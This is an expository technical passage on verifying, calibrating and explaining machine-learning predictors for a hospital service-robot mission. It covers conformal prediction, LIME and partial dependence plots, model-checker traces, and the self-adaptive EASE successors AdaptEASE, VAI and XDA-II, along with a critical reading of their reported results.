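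The reasoning relies on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the calibration examples and the new example were equally likely to have come in any order. Independent random draws from one population satisfy this assumption, but patients on a real ward might come from a different population than the calibration examples. If EASE calibrated on uniformly sampled configurations, a third of the patients would be unsteady and a third inattentive, whereas most of the hospital's patients might be neither. Configurations from a genetic algorithm would be even less representative. The hospital could still use them for training, as long as it calibrated on a separate sample with the same mix of patients as the ward.

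The basic method gives every configuration the same margin, although some are much easier to predict than others. Bortolussi and colleagues therefore divide each calibration error by the standard deviation from smoothed model checking, which is larger where the predictor is less certain. If the 191st smallest ratio is 2.5, standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.04 give margins of 0.025 and 0.1. The 95% guarantee still holds even if the standard deviations measure uncertainty poorly. In an experiment with 500 training and 200 calibration settings, these intervals were wider than the Bayesian ones but corrected the new Gaussian process's overconfidence.

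The developers don't know the true chance of success, f(θ), for the calibration set. They have only the model checker's estimates, so the margin covers the distance from the prediction to another estimate. Bortolussi and colleagues correct for this with a bound of the same kind as Okamoto's. With 500 simulations per setting, they widen the margin by about 0.06, and the combined guarantee drops from 95% to 90% because either the prediction or the simulation may be wrong.

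### Rejecting unreliable predictions

EASE's classifier predicts a label rather than a probability, but conformal prediction also works for labels. It produces a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set contains both "success" and "failure", the prediction is inconclusive at that confidence level.

Suppose the developers calibrate on 250 configurations and want 99% coverage. They take the score that the classifier gave to the wrong label for each configuration, sort the 250 scores and pick the 249th smallest. If that score is 0.9, the set for a new configuration includes every label with a score of at least 0.1. A configuration that scores 0.97 for success gets only the success label, while one that scores 0.8 gets both labels. At 95% coverage, the procedure would add little, because the classifier's own predictions were right for 95% of the test configurations.

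The guarantee is an average over all configurations, so results for a minority can still be poor. For example, if 10% of patients are unsteady, the sets could be right for 99% of the other patients but only 59% of the unsteady ones and still average 95%. Developers can address this by calibrating separately for each group. They could also calibrate separately on the failures, so that the set includes "failure" for at least 99% of the configurations that the model checker would label as failures. This would directly limit the more dangerous kind of error. Each group needs at least 19 calibration examples for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%.

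Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, use conformal prediction to identify unreliable predictions that the system should reject. Their approach, *neural predictive monitoring*, resembles EASE in outline. A slow but dependable tool, such as a model checker, labels many examples, and a neural network learns to reproduce the labels. When the tool's result is inconclusive, they assume the worst, much as EASE labels an uncertain configuration as a failure. The hospital could treat a rejected prediction as "don't know" and have someone monitor the patient.

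Neural predictive monitoring and EASE differ mainly in what the predictor takes as input. Neural predictive monitoring uses the system's current state to predict whether a violation will occur within a set time. EASE's classifier uses seven factors that describe a mission as it begins. They include the doctor's starting position, but not which services the robot has finished or how much time remains. Partway through a mission, the classifier therefore predicts the outcome of a new mission that starts with the current battery charge, robot speed and patient.

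A monitor for the ward would need the patient's fatigue, everyone's positions, the current service and the time remaining as inputs. It would also need training examples from many points during a mission. Cairoli and colleagues let the designer draw these examples either evenly from all possible states or according to how often the system visits each state. The guarantee applies only to the chosen distribution, so the second option would be more useful to a hospital. Some of the state may also be hard to observe. For example, a fatigue sensor gives noisy readings. The approach has a version for partial and noisy measurements, but such measurements make accurate predictions harder.

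### When people may do very different things

A single interval can be correct but too wide to be useful. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) considers a car approaching a junction, where it may turn left, turn right or go straight on. If one choice breaks a traffic rule and the others are safe, an interval that covers all three will extend from clearly unsafe to clearly safe. A similar problem arises when a robot leads a patient who may either follow it or sit down.

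Their monitor predicts *robustness*, a number that is positive if a property holds and negative if it doesn't, and whose size indicates the margin. For the rule "stay more than one metre from visitors", the robustness is the robot's closest distance to a visitor minus one metre, so a closest distance of 1.4 metres gives a robustness of 0.4.

The method, called GenQPM, works as follows:

1. A generative model learns from recorded trajectories and produces many possible futures from the current state.
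2. A classifier sorts these futures into modes, such as "turns left" or "goes straight on".
3. For each mode, the software calculates the robustness of every future and takes a low and a high quantile as a provisional interval.
4. It compares such intervals with the true robustness of calibration trajectories in the same mode, and widens or narrows them to reach the required coverage.

The last step uses the error score

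e = max(q_low − t, t − q_high)

where t is the true robustness, and q_low and q_high are the ends of the provisional interval. If that interval runs from 0.2 to 1.5 and the true value is 0.1, e is 0.1. If the true value is 1.0, e is −0.5, because the value lies well inside. The software finds the adjustment by ranking these scores, as in ordinary conformal prediction. If enough of them are negative, the adjustment is negative too and the interval shrinks.

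The experiments used 3,000 synthetic trajectories for training and 600 synthetic starting states for calibration. In one case, a pedestrian might or might not cross the road, and a tree hid the pedestrian from the car part of the time. Cairoli and colleagues report that the intervals for separate modes were substantially narrower than those of a monitor that ignores modes.

The coverage guarantee now holds for every mode, so good predictions for a common mode can't offset bad ones for a rare mode. Within each mode, the guarantee is still an average over starting states. It also applies to the modes as the classifier defines them, so if a classifier learned from data sometimes confuses a left turn with a right turn, coverage for the true modes may fall short. The generative model may also produce too few examples of rare modes for reliable quantiles. Whenever a new pedestrian or vehicle appears,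 the old calibration data no longer match the situation. The software then recalibrates using simulated behaviour for the new pedestrian or vehicle, so the intervals are reliable only if that simulation is accurate.

The intervals are also conditional on the patient's behavior. A nurse might learn from them that the escort will finish safely if the patient keeps following, and probably won't if the patient sits down. The guarantee doesn't cover how likely the patient is to do either. The generative model produces both kinds of future in some proportion, but that proportion reflects the people in its training data, who may not behave like this patient.

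Unlike EASE, GenQPM doesn't need a formal model, because it can learn from recorded trajectories. Conformal prediction can also use real missions for calibration, even if the predictor learned only from simulations. If a hospital recorded the predicted and actual outcomes of 200 escorts, it could calibrate EASE's classifier on those instead of on Uppaal simulations. The guarantee would then apply to real outcomes, as long as new missions resembled the recorded ones.

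## Explaining a predicted success or failure

A doctor who sees even a reliable prediction of failure still doesn't know what to change. EASE uses LIME to explain single predictions and partial dependence plots to show average effects. Both methods feed configurations to the trained classifier and compare its scores, so they work with any predictor.

### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a complicated predictor by fitting a simple one to its output near the case in question. For a configuration x, the explanation is the simple model g* given by

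g* = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)]

- f is the predictor, and f(z) is its score for a configuration z.
- G is the set of simple models to choose from, usually weighted sums, and g is one of them.
- πₓ(z) measures how close z is to x. (It has no connection with the success threshold π.)
- L measures how badly g reproduces the predictor's scores near x.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of factors in g.
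- "argmin" means the g that makes the total as small as possible.

The usual choice for L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum covers many variations z of the original configuration, and z′ is a simplified version of z that people can read. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse the standard software for data in tables, which is the kind EASE uses. For the robot moving at 40 centimetres per second, it works roughly as follows:

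1. The software divides each continuous factor into four bins, with a quarter of the training configurations in each. The robot falls into the slowest bin, at or below 49.60 centimetres per second.
2. It generates new configurations, 5,000 by default. For each factor it picks a bin at random and then a value within that bin.
3. The classifier scores them all. At 72 microseconds each, this takes about a third of a second. The model checker would need 25 days, so LIME could not work with it directly.
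4. For each new configuration, the software writes 1 for every factor in the same bin or category as the original and 0 for every other factor. These seven digits are z′.
5. It gives more weight to configurations that match the original in more factors.
6. It fits the sum g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z₁′ + … + w₇z₇′. The weights w₁ to w₇ are the explanation.

If step 5 treats all the configurations almost equally, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for a weight reduces to the average score in the original's bin minus the average score in the other bins. For example, if the average predicted probability of failure were 0.85 in the slowest bin and 0.50 in the others, speed would have a weight of 0.35.

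### The slow robot and the fast one

Bersani and colleagues found that the slow robot's speed, with a weight of 0.35, was the main reason for its low estimated probability of success, 0.028. The patient's nominal free-will profile and good health counted against failure, with a weight of −0.24. At 85 centimetres per second, the estimate was 0.969, and the main reasons for success were the patient's profile and health, with weights of up to 0.21.

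Both estimates fall within the model checker's intervals (0 to 0.1 and 0.87 to 0.97). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier trained on labels should give a score close to 0 or 1 for any configuration far from the threshold.

The two plots are also easy to misread side by side because positive weights count towards failure in the first and towards success in the second. Good health helps the mission in both cases, but its weight is negative in the first plot and positive in the second.

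The boundary of 49.60 centimetres per second marks off the slowest quarter of the training configurations. It isn't a limit of the robot, and a different sample would have moved it. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that two cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation. The fastest bin begins at 82.65 centimetres per second, so a robot at 85 and a robot at 100 would get the same weights, even if the classifier expected the first to succeed and the second to fail.

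Two nearly identical cases on either side of a boundary can get quite different weights. In this test, the doctor started at x = 3062.5 and y = 761.2 centimetres, exactly on the upper boundary of both position bins. One more centimetre along each axis would have put the doctor in the next bins. The change probably wouldn't have mattered here, because position was among the least important factors, but it could matter in a mission where the doctor's walk decides the outcome.

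### Averages over many configurations

The formula for a partial dependence plot is

f_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)] = ∫ f(x_S, X_C) dP(X_C)

Here x_S is a value of the factor under study, or of two factors together. X_C stands for all the other factors, which vary at random with distribution P, and E is the average over that variation. With a sample of n configurations, the software computes

f_S(x_S) ≈ (1/n) Σ f(x_S, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾)

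where x_C⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the other factors of configuration i. To find the effect of inattention, for example, it takes 500 configurations, makes every patient inattentive, leaves everything else alone and averages the 500 scores. It then does the same for focused and nominal patients.

Bersani and colleagues first used *permutation importance* to choose which factors to plot. This method shuffles the values of one factor among the configurations and measures how much the classifier's accuracy drops. The four most important factors were the patient's free-will profile and health and the robot's speed and battery charge. The average scores for combinations of profile and health were:

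| Patient | Healthy | Sick | Unsteady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Nominal | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Inattentive | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

For inattentive patients, the average stays below 0.05 whatever their health. Since the scores refer to the success label, these patients might still complete the mission much more than 5% of the time.

The table also shows why a plot of one factor can mislead. The plot for health alone gives healthy patients an average of about 0.5, but two groups of healthy patients score 0.75 and the third scores 0.01. The average also depends on the sample, in which a third of the patients are inattentive. If only 5% of a hospital's patients were inattentive, the average for healthy patients would be about 0.71.

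According to *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), plots of single factors are enough if the predictor adds up a separate contribution from each factor. Each plot then recovers the exact shape of its factor's contribution, apart from a constant. The effects of profile and health don't add up in this way, since good health helps a focused patient a great deal but doesn't help an inattentive one at all.

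The average peaks at robot speeds between 75 and 85 centimetres per second and drops at speeds below 50 or above 85. At speeds between 60 and 70, the battery charge makes almost no difference as long as it is at least 11.5 volts. The paper doesn't explain why faster robots do worse. Perhaps they leave the patient behind and have to stop and wait, but a plot of averages can't confirm that.

### The tired patient and the controller settings

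In the service-robot study, Bersani and colleagues used LIME to explain a predicted patient fatigue of 79%. The patient's age had the largest weight, 0.31, while a robot speed above 82.3 centimetres per second lowered the prediction, with a weight of −0.29. They then changed the doctor's speed and position, and the prediction fell to 43%.

LIME didn't determine which new values to use. A weight compares the current bin with all the other bins together, so it doesn't show whether the doctor should slow down a little or a lot. The second plot lists only the five most important factors, which no longer include the doctor's speed or position, so a doctor looking at it would not see what had changed. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) calls changing a case according to its LIME weights a misuse of the method. It is safer to treat the weights as suggestions about which factors to investigate,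 then try several values with the predictor and check the best one with the model checker.

The negative weight for robot speed is also worth checking, because it may arise partly from the model's fatigue equations, which leave out walking speed. A nurse who questioned why a faster robot would be less tiring would have noticed a weakness in the model.

In the same study's partial dependence plots, average success ranged only from about 0.26 to 0.33 across the controller's fatigue limits, and the range was similar for its distance limits. In the earlier experiment, the patient's attention made a difference of more than 0.45.

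An average could understate the settings' effect on some patients. If the settings made no difference for inattentive or unsteady patients, who make up five-ninths of the sample, an overall rise of 7 percentage points would mean a rise of about 16 points for everyone else. *Individual conditional expectation curves*, which *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows alongside a partial dependence plot, would reveal this difference because each configuration has its own line.

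### How far to trust the weights

Because LIME generates its variations at random, two runs on the same case can give different weights. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs on one case from a breast cancer dataset, each selecting the five most important features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs. According to *BayLIME* (2020), the problem gets worse when engineers save time by generating fewer variations.

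Fixing this problem in EASE would take fairly little computation. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the weights settle on fixed values as the number of variations grows, and EASE's classifier could score 100,000 variations in about seven seconds. Engineers can't easily know in advance how many are enough, but they can repeat the explanation and compare the results. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes measures for such comparisons. Engineers could also avoid random variations by using only the training examples, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that this can give a poor approximation where examples are scarce. EASE has about 28 configurations for each type of patient, so its examples are scarce nearly everywhere. Fixing the random seed would give the doctor the same plot every time, but it would only hide the variation.

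The size of the neighbourhood is a harder problem, and more variations don't solve it. In the standard software, the closeness measure is

πₓ(z) = e^(−m/(2ν²))

where m is the number of factors in which z differs from the original and ν is the width of the neighbourhood. Garreau and von Luxburg found that a weight can change from positive to negative as ν changes. They recommend a wide neighbourhood and consider the default, ν² = 0.75 × the number of factors, satisfactory. With EASE's seven factors, however, a configuration that differs from the original in every factor still counts 51% as much as one that matches it completely. The explanation is then hardly local at all.

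For example, the classifier predicts that an inattentive, unsteady patient's mission will fail, and better health wouldn't help. The average score for inattentive patients is 0.03 if they are unsteady and 0.01 if they are healthy. But most of LIME's variations contain focused or nominal patients, for whom unsteadiness matters a great deal. A rough calculation from the averages in the table, using the default width, gives unsteadiness a weight of about 0.37 towards failure. This is slightly more than the weight for the slow robot's speed, even though unsteadiness makes no practical difference to this patient.

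Garreau and von Luxburg describe the same kind of error in predictors made of decision trees, which include EASE's gradient boosting machine. LIME can give a factor a large weight where the predictor's output is completely flat, because the output changes somewhere else. They expect such errors to be less visible when there are many factors, but EASE has only seven. The weights also depend on the number of bins. In one of their experiments, changing from four bins to five reduced all the weights almost to zero, although the predictor hadn't changed.

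Some of these errors are easy to catch. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can measure how well the simple model fits the predictor's scores and show the result to the user. EASE could also test each reason by changing only that factor and running the classifier again. For the inattentive patient, this test would show that better health does not change the prediction.

### What the explanation is about

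LIME and partial dependence plots explain the classifier, not the orchestrator's rules, so when the classifier is wrong, even a perfect explanation gives the reasons for a mistake, though those reasons can help people discover it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on new examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject but happened to be common in one group of messages. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this. Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that LIME gives a factor the predictor ignores a weight of zero, apart from random variation, so a large weight at least shows that the predictor uses the factor somewhere.

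Bersani and colleagues also interpret their partial dependence plots causally, taking them to show how much success would change on average if someone changed the factor. This is reasonable inside the model because the Sampler sets each factor at random and independently of the others, as in a randomised experiment. Slow robots, for example, are no more likely than fast ones to be paired with unsteady patients. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* gives the general condition for a causal reading, which is that the other factors must satisfy the *back-door criterion*. Roughly, holding them fixed must remove every misleading association between the factor and the outcome. Random sampling prevents such associations from arising, so the main remaining error inside the model comes from the classifier.

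The causal reading needs more support on a real ward, where one factor may affect another. *Causal Dependence Plots* separates a factor's direct effect, with everything else held fixed, from its total effect, which includes its effect through other factors. For example, a fast robot might make a nervous patient less willing to follow it. EASE treats attention as a fixed trait of the patient, so its plot for speed would leave out this part of the effect.

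A different problem would arise if the hospital retrained the classifier on records of real missions. Nurses might choose a slow speed for patients who seem to be in pain, and slow speeds would then appear to cause failures that were really due to the pain. Garreau and von Luxburg describe a well-known case of this kind, in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, probably because these patients were treated sooner. A faithful explanation would correctly show that the model treats asthma as protective, but it would be dangerous to use that explanation as medical advice.

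If the records included pain, the hospital could adjust for it. But as *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes, observational data alone can't establish that the back-door criterion holds. Someone has to argue from knowledge of the ward that no important confounder is missing from the records. The hospital could instead vary the robot's speed at random within a safe range and compare the outcomes.

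### Whether EASE needed a black box

Many of these difficulties arise because the classifier is too complicated to read. A single decision tree may be simple enough to read directly, and its explanation for a prediction is the path of questions that led to it. This explanation doesn't require fitting a second model or choosing a neighbourhood, and the tree learns its boundaries from the outcomes instead of taking them from the quartiles of the data.

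In Bersani and colleagues' comparison, the median AUC was 0.926 for a decision tree and 0.988 for a gradient boosting machine. This means the tree scored a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success about 7% of the time, and the gradient boosting machine about 1% of the time. That difference could easily justify the more complicated predictor for a hospital that acts on the predictions.

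The case isn't settled, however, because the paper doesn't report the tree's size or its errors on the second sample. Without the errors, nobody can compare how many failing missions each method would have wrongly predicted to succeed. The size matters because a path of 15 questions would be little use to a busy doctor. A hospital could run both the tree and the more accurate classifier, show the doctor the tree's reasons only when the predictions match, and ask someone to look more closely when they differ.

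### Explanations from the formal model

Engineers can also get explanations from the formal model. When a conventional model checker finds that a system can break a rule, it usually produces a *counterexample trace*, a step-by-step record of one run that breaks it.

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) applies this to drones that search a disaster area under human command. In one scenario, a failing drone can only come down on a hangar full of the team's equipment or on a public car park, and it needs the commander's permission to hit the hangar. The model checker, MCMAS, reported that the formula requiring this permission was violated. The engineer followed the trace and saw that the commander had refused. The engineer can also step through a simulation that lists which actions are permitted or forbidden and why, including any ethical principle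 behind the reasons. The model had 11 agents and about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states, yet MCMAS checked it in under ten seconds.

The method doesn't transfer directly to the hospital mission. MCMAS works on models with a finite number of states, while positions and fatigue on the ward vary continuously. Also, one run that breaks the rule "the drone must have permission" proves that the design can break it, but one failed run of the hospital mission proves very little, because every configuration can fail occasionally. To refute the claim that a mission succeeds at least 80% of the time, an engineer would need a set of failed runs with a combined probability of more than 20%.

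Single runs are still useful for finding out how a mission fails. In the corridor study by Lestingi and colleagues, one run showed the controller's rest rule delaying the person with the respiratory disease until the time limit had passed. A LIME explanation that included health as a factor but not that rule could only have attributed the low chance of success to the disease. An engineer who saw the run could change the rule or the time limit, and either change might prevent the failure.

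A doctor in the middle of a visit has little use for a long trace of locations, clock values and messages. A short ranking from LIME is much quicker to read, and it includes factors the doctor may be able to change, such as the robot's speed. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* offers its traces to engineers and acknowledges that answers in ordinary language would serve end users better. For the slow robot, such an answer might be that time usually runs out during the last escort. An engineer would want both the trace, to find a fault in the rules, and the LIME weights, to check that the classifier has learned something sensible.

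EASE already simulates thousands of failed runs before a mission, and it could save a few for each configuration. When the classifier predicts a failure, EASE could show the doctor a plain-language account of a failed run from the most similar configuration. The patient in that run would be slightly different from the one in the corridor, so the doctor would have to treat the account as an example of what might go wrong.

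## Changing the mission while it runs

AdaptEASE and VAI, the 2026 successors to EASE, can change a mission without waiting for a person to decide. AdaptEASE looks for a better configuration when a mission seems likely to go badly. VAI (short for "verify, augment, improve") also corrects the predictor when the chosen change doesn't work.

### The MAPE-K loop on the ward

VAI builds on the MAPE-K loop for self-adaptive software. Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Augment, Improve*, apply it to the hospital mission. They separate the factors that the software can only observe, such as the patient's health and the battery charge, from those it can change:

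| Controllable factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Robot's speed | 30 to 100 cm/s |
| Patient's walking speed | 30 to 100 cm/s |
| Doctor's walking speed | 30 to 100 cm/s |
| Maximum distance between robot and person | 5.0 to 7.5 m |
| Minimum distance between robot and person | 2.0 to 4.5 m |
| Fatigue at which a person should stop | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Fatigue at which a person may set off again | 0.1 to 0.4 |

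Suppose the hospital requires a chance of success above 90%. The loop then works as follows:

1. *Monitor* updates the current configuration, ν, from the sensor readings.
2. *Analyse* runs the predictor, g, on this configuration. If g(ν) is 0.9 or lower, the software expects a violation and starts planning a change.
3. *Plan* keeps the observed factors as they are and searches the controllable ones for a new configuration, ν′, that should meet the requirement.
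4. *Execute* sends the commands that move the mission from ν to ν′. The Knowledge store keeps a record of both configurations.

The predictor is a regressor. It can make forecasts partway through a mission because its inputs include the time limit and the percentage of the mission already completed, which were not among EASE's original seven factors.

The software has less control over some of these factors than the table suggests. It can set the robot's speed, but it can only ask a patient to walk faster. If the patient doesn't, the mission never reaches the configuration that the software evaluated.

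### Trading success against fatigue

The planner has two objectives, a high chance of success and low human fatigue. These can conflict, as they did when the administrator's best setting let the patient become more tired. The planner therefore looks for configurations that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other configuration improves one objective without making the other worse.

If P is the predicted chance of success and F the predicted fatigue, configuration a *dominates* configuration b when

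P(a) ≥ P(b) and F(a) ≤ F(b)

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. For example, suppose the planner is comparing these three options:

| Option | Predicted success | Predicted fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.60 |
| B | 92% | 0.45 |
| C | 91% | 0.50 |

B dominates C because it is more likely to succeed and less tiring. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are Pareto-optimal.

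Benecchi and colleagues search for such options with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that K. Deb and colleagues published in 2002. In each round, it creates new candidates from the old ones, pools the two sets and sorts them into groups. The first group contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates, the second contains those that only members of the first dominate, and so on. The algorithm fills the next batch one group at a time, starting with the first. If only part of a group fits, it keeps the candidates in that group that differ most from their neighbours, so that the final batch offers a range of compromises.

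Benecchi and colleagues don't specify a rule for choosing between A and B. One natural rule would be to take the option that tires the patient least among those with a predicted chance of success above 90%. Here that is B, which leaves a margin of only two percentage points for errors in the prediction.

The search needs a fast predictor because it evaluates many candidates. With 100 candidates per round, 100 rounds would require 10,000 evaluations. In the VAI experiments, the model checker took an average of 16.45 seconds per configuration, so the search would last almost 46 hours. One of the regressors in the same experiments took 0.015 seconds per prediction, which would shorten the search to two and a half minutes. Systems with few options can manage without a predictor. *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making* (2021) describes self-adaptive systems that run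 statistical model checking on their options during operation.

### Why a search finds overrated configurations

AdaptEASE, from the same group of researchers as EASE, uses predictors to balance the robot's performance against people's comfort (Lestingi, Bersani and colleagues, 2026, *Proactive self-adaptation and assurance of explainable Human–Machine Teaming*). The robot adapts without waiting for the model checker, which assesses the change separately and reports the result to the people involved.

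Optimising 1,000 configurations of a healthcare mission raised their predicted performance by a statistically significant amount. The model checker confirmed an increase for 75% of the configurations.

The model checker therefore didn't confirm the promised improvement for one change in four. The 75% figure doesn't show whether those unconfirmed changes had no effect or did harm. It may also include improvements too small to make the mission likely to succeed, such as a rise in the probability of success from 20% to 40%. And if confirmation only meant that the second estimate was higher than the first, a change with no effect would be confirmed about half the time by chance.

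When software chooses the configuration that an imperfect predictor rates highest, that configuration tends to perform worse than predicted. A configuration can get a high rating because it is good or because the predictor overestimates it, and searching for high ratings favors both. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*.

Suppose that 100 candidate configurations all have a true success probability of 85%, and that the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three percentage points. Each candidate has about a 5% chance of being rated above 90%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 is rated that high is more than 99%. The highest rating averages about 92.5%. The search will therefore almost always find a candidate that appears to meet the 90% requirement, although none does.

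A real predictor tends to make similar errors on similar configurations, so 100 candidates don't provide 100 independent chances of error. But it can therefore also overrate a whole region of configurations, and a genetic algorithm that finds one good rating there will produce more candidates nearby. Such regions are most likely where training examples are scarce. The predictor in the VAI experiments learned from 500 configurations, fewer than two for each combination of patient and doctor profiles.

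Benecchi and colleagues consider wrong predictions of success more serious than wrong predictions of failure, because a wrong prediction of success can lead the mission into a configuration that doesn't work. In their example, the predictor indicates that a new speed and position for the robot will work, but the battery is too low and the robot strands the patient. Searching for high ratings makes this error more common.

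The experiments began with 100 change requests, and 50 of the resulting changes failed to reach the goal of a success probability above 90%. Only 6.7% of the EASE classifier's predicted successes were wrong on randomly chosen configurations. The two figures come from different predictors and different tests, and overrated settings may not account for all 50 failures. For a very inattentive patient, for instance, perhaps no setting would have worked. Still, a predictor's accuracy on random configurations is a poor guide to how well it will work for choosing new ones.

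### How VAI repairs the predictor

VAI uses the failed changes as training data. A separate software layer runs in the background, so the main loop can keep making quick decisions with the existing predictor. Each time the planner chooses a configuration, this layer goes through up to three stages.

In the first stage, *verify*, the layer evaluates the chosen configuration with a slower but more accurate reference. The reference can be a detailed simulator or a formal model analysed with statistical model checking, and Benecchi and colleagues assume that it matches the real system. If the predictor and the reference give different results on whether the configuration meets the requirement, the layer records a *drift*.

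With a threshold of 0.9, a prediction of 0.93 and a reference value of 0.78 count as a drift. So do 0.905 and 0.895, although they differ by only 0.01. Values of 0.99 and 0.91 don't count, despite a difference of 0.08. The rule therefore detects errors only if they change the decision, whatever their size. Near the threshold, it can also react to chance variation in the model checker's estimate. This wastes some computing time but does little harm, because the layer still adds correctly labelled examples.

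In the second stage, *augment*, the layer generates new configurations close to the one that caused the drift. It uses a measure of distance that can handle both numbers and categories. The user can choose between three sampling methods:

- *Random sampling* draws configurations evenly from everything within a set distance.
- *Kernel density estimation* looks at the existing training configurations in the area, estimates which combinations of values are common there, and draws new ones in the same proportions.
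- *Explanation-driven augmentation* applies LIME to the predictor and varies the most influential factors the most. In the example that Benecchi and colleagues give, the robot's speed has the largest weight and the lower fatigue limit the smallest, so the new configurations cover a wide range of speeds and a narrow range of fatigue limits.

Random sampling needs no assumptions, but with so many factors it can produce many configurations that add little information. The density method favours realistic combinations only if the training data are realistic. It also draws most of its new examples from where existing examples are concentrated, which is a weakness because drifts tend to occur where examples are scarce.

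The explanation-driven method relies on explanations of wrong predictions. Suppose the predictor approved the robot with the low battery because it had never learned that battery charge matters. LIME would correctly show that charge has little influence on the prediction, so the method would hardly vary the charge. The new examples would still teach the predictor that missions fail in this area, but not that a fuller battery would prevent these failures.

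In the last stage, *improve*, the reference evaluates the new configurations. The layer adds them to the original training data, retrains the predictor and puts the new version in the Knowledge store. If the mission is still running, its later decisions can use the new predictor.

### How much the repair helped

Benecchi and colleagues tested VAI on two versions of the hospital mission. In both, the predictor was first trained on 500 configurations, and each repair added 50 more. The first was a simplified trial that used another regressor, trained on 1,000 configurations, as the reference. The second used Uppaal's statistical model checker.

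The researchers ran 100 requests, each from a configuration that didn't meet the 90% requirement. They repeated the repair process 50 times, starting from the 50 failed changes, and ran the original 100 requests again after the repairs. To measure the improvement in accuracy, they calculated

Δ = (E_before − E_after) / E_before × 100%

where E is the difference between the predicted chance of success and the reference value. For example, if the error falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the improvement is 20%. They also measured how many more requests reached the goal.

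| Sampling method | Error reduction, regressor as reference | Error reduction, model checker as reference | Gain in success rate, regressor | Gain in success rate, model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-driven | 9.43% | 20.91% | 7.17 points | 11.33 points |
| Density-based | 8.70% | 17.13% | 6.83 points | 10.33 points |
| Random | 7.65% | 15.81% | 6.67 points | 10.00 points |

Repairs worked better with the model checker than with the second regressor. This makes sense because errors in an approximate reference carry over to the predictor.

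The success rates improved by a useful but limited amount. If half the requests succeeded before the repairs in both versions, the best method raised the figure to about 61%, so almost four changes in ten still missed the goal. (The paper gives the average gain with the model checker as 10.88 points, but the three published figures average 10.55.)

The sampling method made little difference to this outcome. With the model checker, the best and worst methods were 1.33 percentage points apart, or about one request in 75.

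It is also unclear whether the explanation-driven method was reliably better at reducing errors. With the regressor as reference, the researchers found no statistically significant differences between the methods. With the model checker, explanation-driven sampling differed significantly from both alternatives, but the published effect sizes are hard to reconcile with the averages. The measure they used, from A. Vargha and H. D. Delaney, is

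A = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y)

Here X is a result from the first method and Y a result from the second, so 0.5 means that neither tends to be higher. The paper reports 0.38 for explanation-driven against random sampling, and 0.40 for explanation-driven against density-based sampling. It calls both effects negligible, but they are small on its own scale, where an effect counts as small once the value rises to 0.56 or falls to 0.44.

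The direction of the result is a bigger problem because 0.38, taken literally, means that the explanation-driven method usually produced a *smaller* improvement than random sampling. *Efficient Self-Adaptation through Explanation-Driven White-Box Optimization* (Negri, Nicolosi et al., 2026), which two of the VAI researchers co-wrote, reports the same measure so that values above 0.5 favour the first method. Under that convention, 0.38 would also favour random sampling.

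There are two plausible explanations. The VAI researchers may have calculated the measure from the remaining error, where lower is better, or swapped the methods. In either case, explanation-driven sampling did win slightly more often than not. Alternatively, a few very large improvements may have raised the average for explanation-driven sampling although its typical result was worse. The p-values can't settle this because they show only that the distributions differ, not which method is better. The researchers have published their code and data, so someone could check.

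The experiment also leaves two questions open. Benecchi and colleagues reran the same 100 requests, so the results don't show how well a repaired predictor handles new ones. The rerun does test whether the search moves on to another overrated region, since the planner has to choose again each time. The only comparison without sampling near the drift was no repair at all, so some of the benefit may come from having 10% more training data. A test with 50 extra configurations from anywhere in the factors' ranges would separate the effect of more data from the effect of sampling near the drift.

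The model checker took most of the time, averaging 16.45 seconds per label. Sampling took about a second with the explanation-driven method, a tenth of a second with the density method and a thousandth with random sampling. Producing 50 new labels one after another would take almost 14 minutes. The longest time limit in the experiments was 700, presumably in seconds, or just under 12 minutes. A repair could therefore easily finish too late for the mission that prompted it, unless the hospital ran several simulations in parallel.

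Benecchi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one benchmark with one version of the MAPE-K loop. They suggest trying VAI on autonomous driving and manufacturing next.

### Using explanations to speed up the search

Even with a fast predictor, the search may take too long. In June 2026, Negri and colleagues published XDA-II, a method that uses explanations to plan the change itself, whereas in VAI they help to choose training examples. The main purpose of XDA-II is to reach decisions faster, and Negri and colleagues treat any benefit to human understanding as a side effect.

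XDA-II does much of its work before the mission. It has a separate classifier for each requirement. For each training example and each controllable factor, it calculates how the predicted chance of meeting the requirement changes as that factor varies. These are the individual curves behind a partial dependence plot. It then multiplies the curves for all the requirements:

score(j, s, x) = ∏ᵢ PDPᵢⱼ(s, x)

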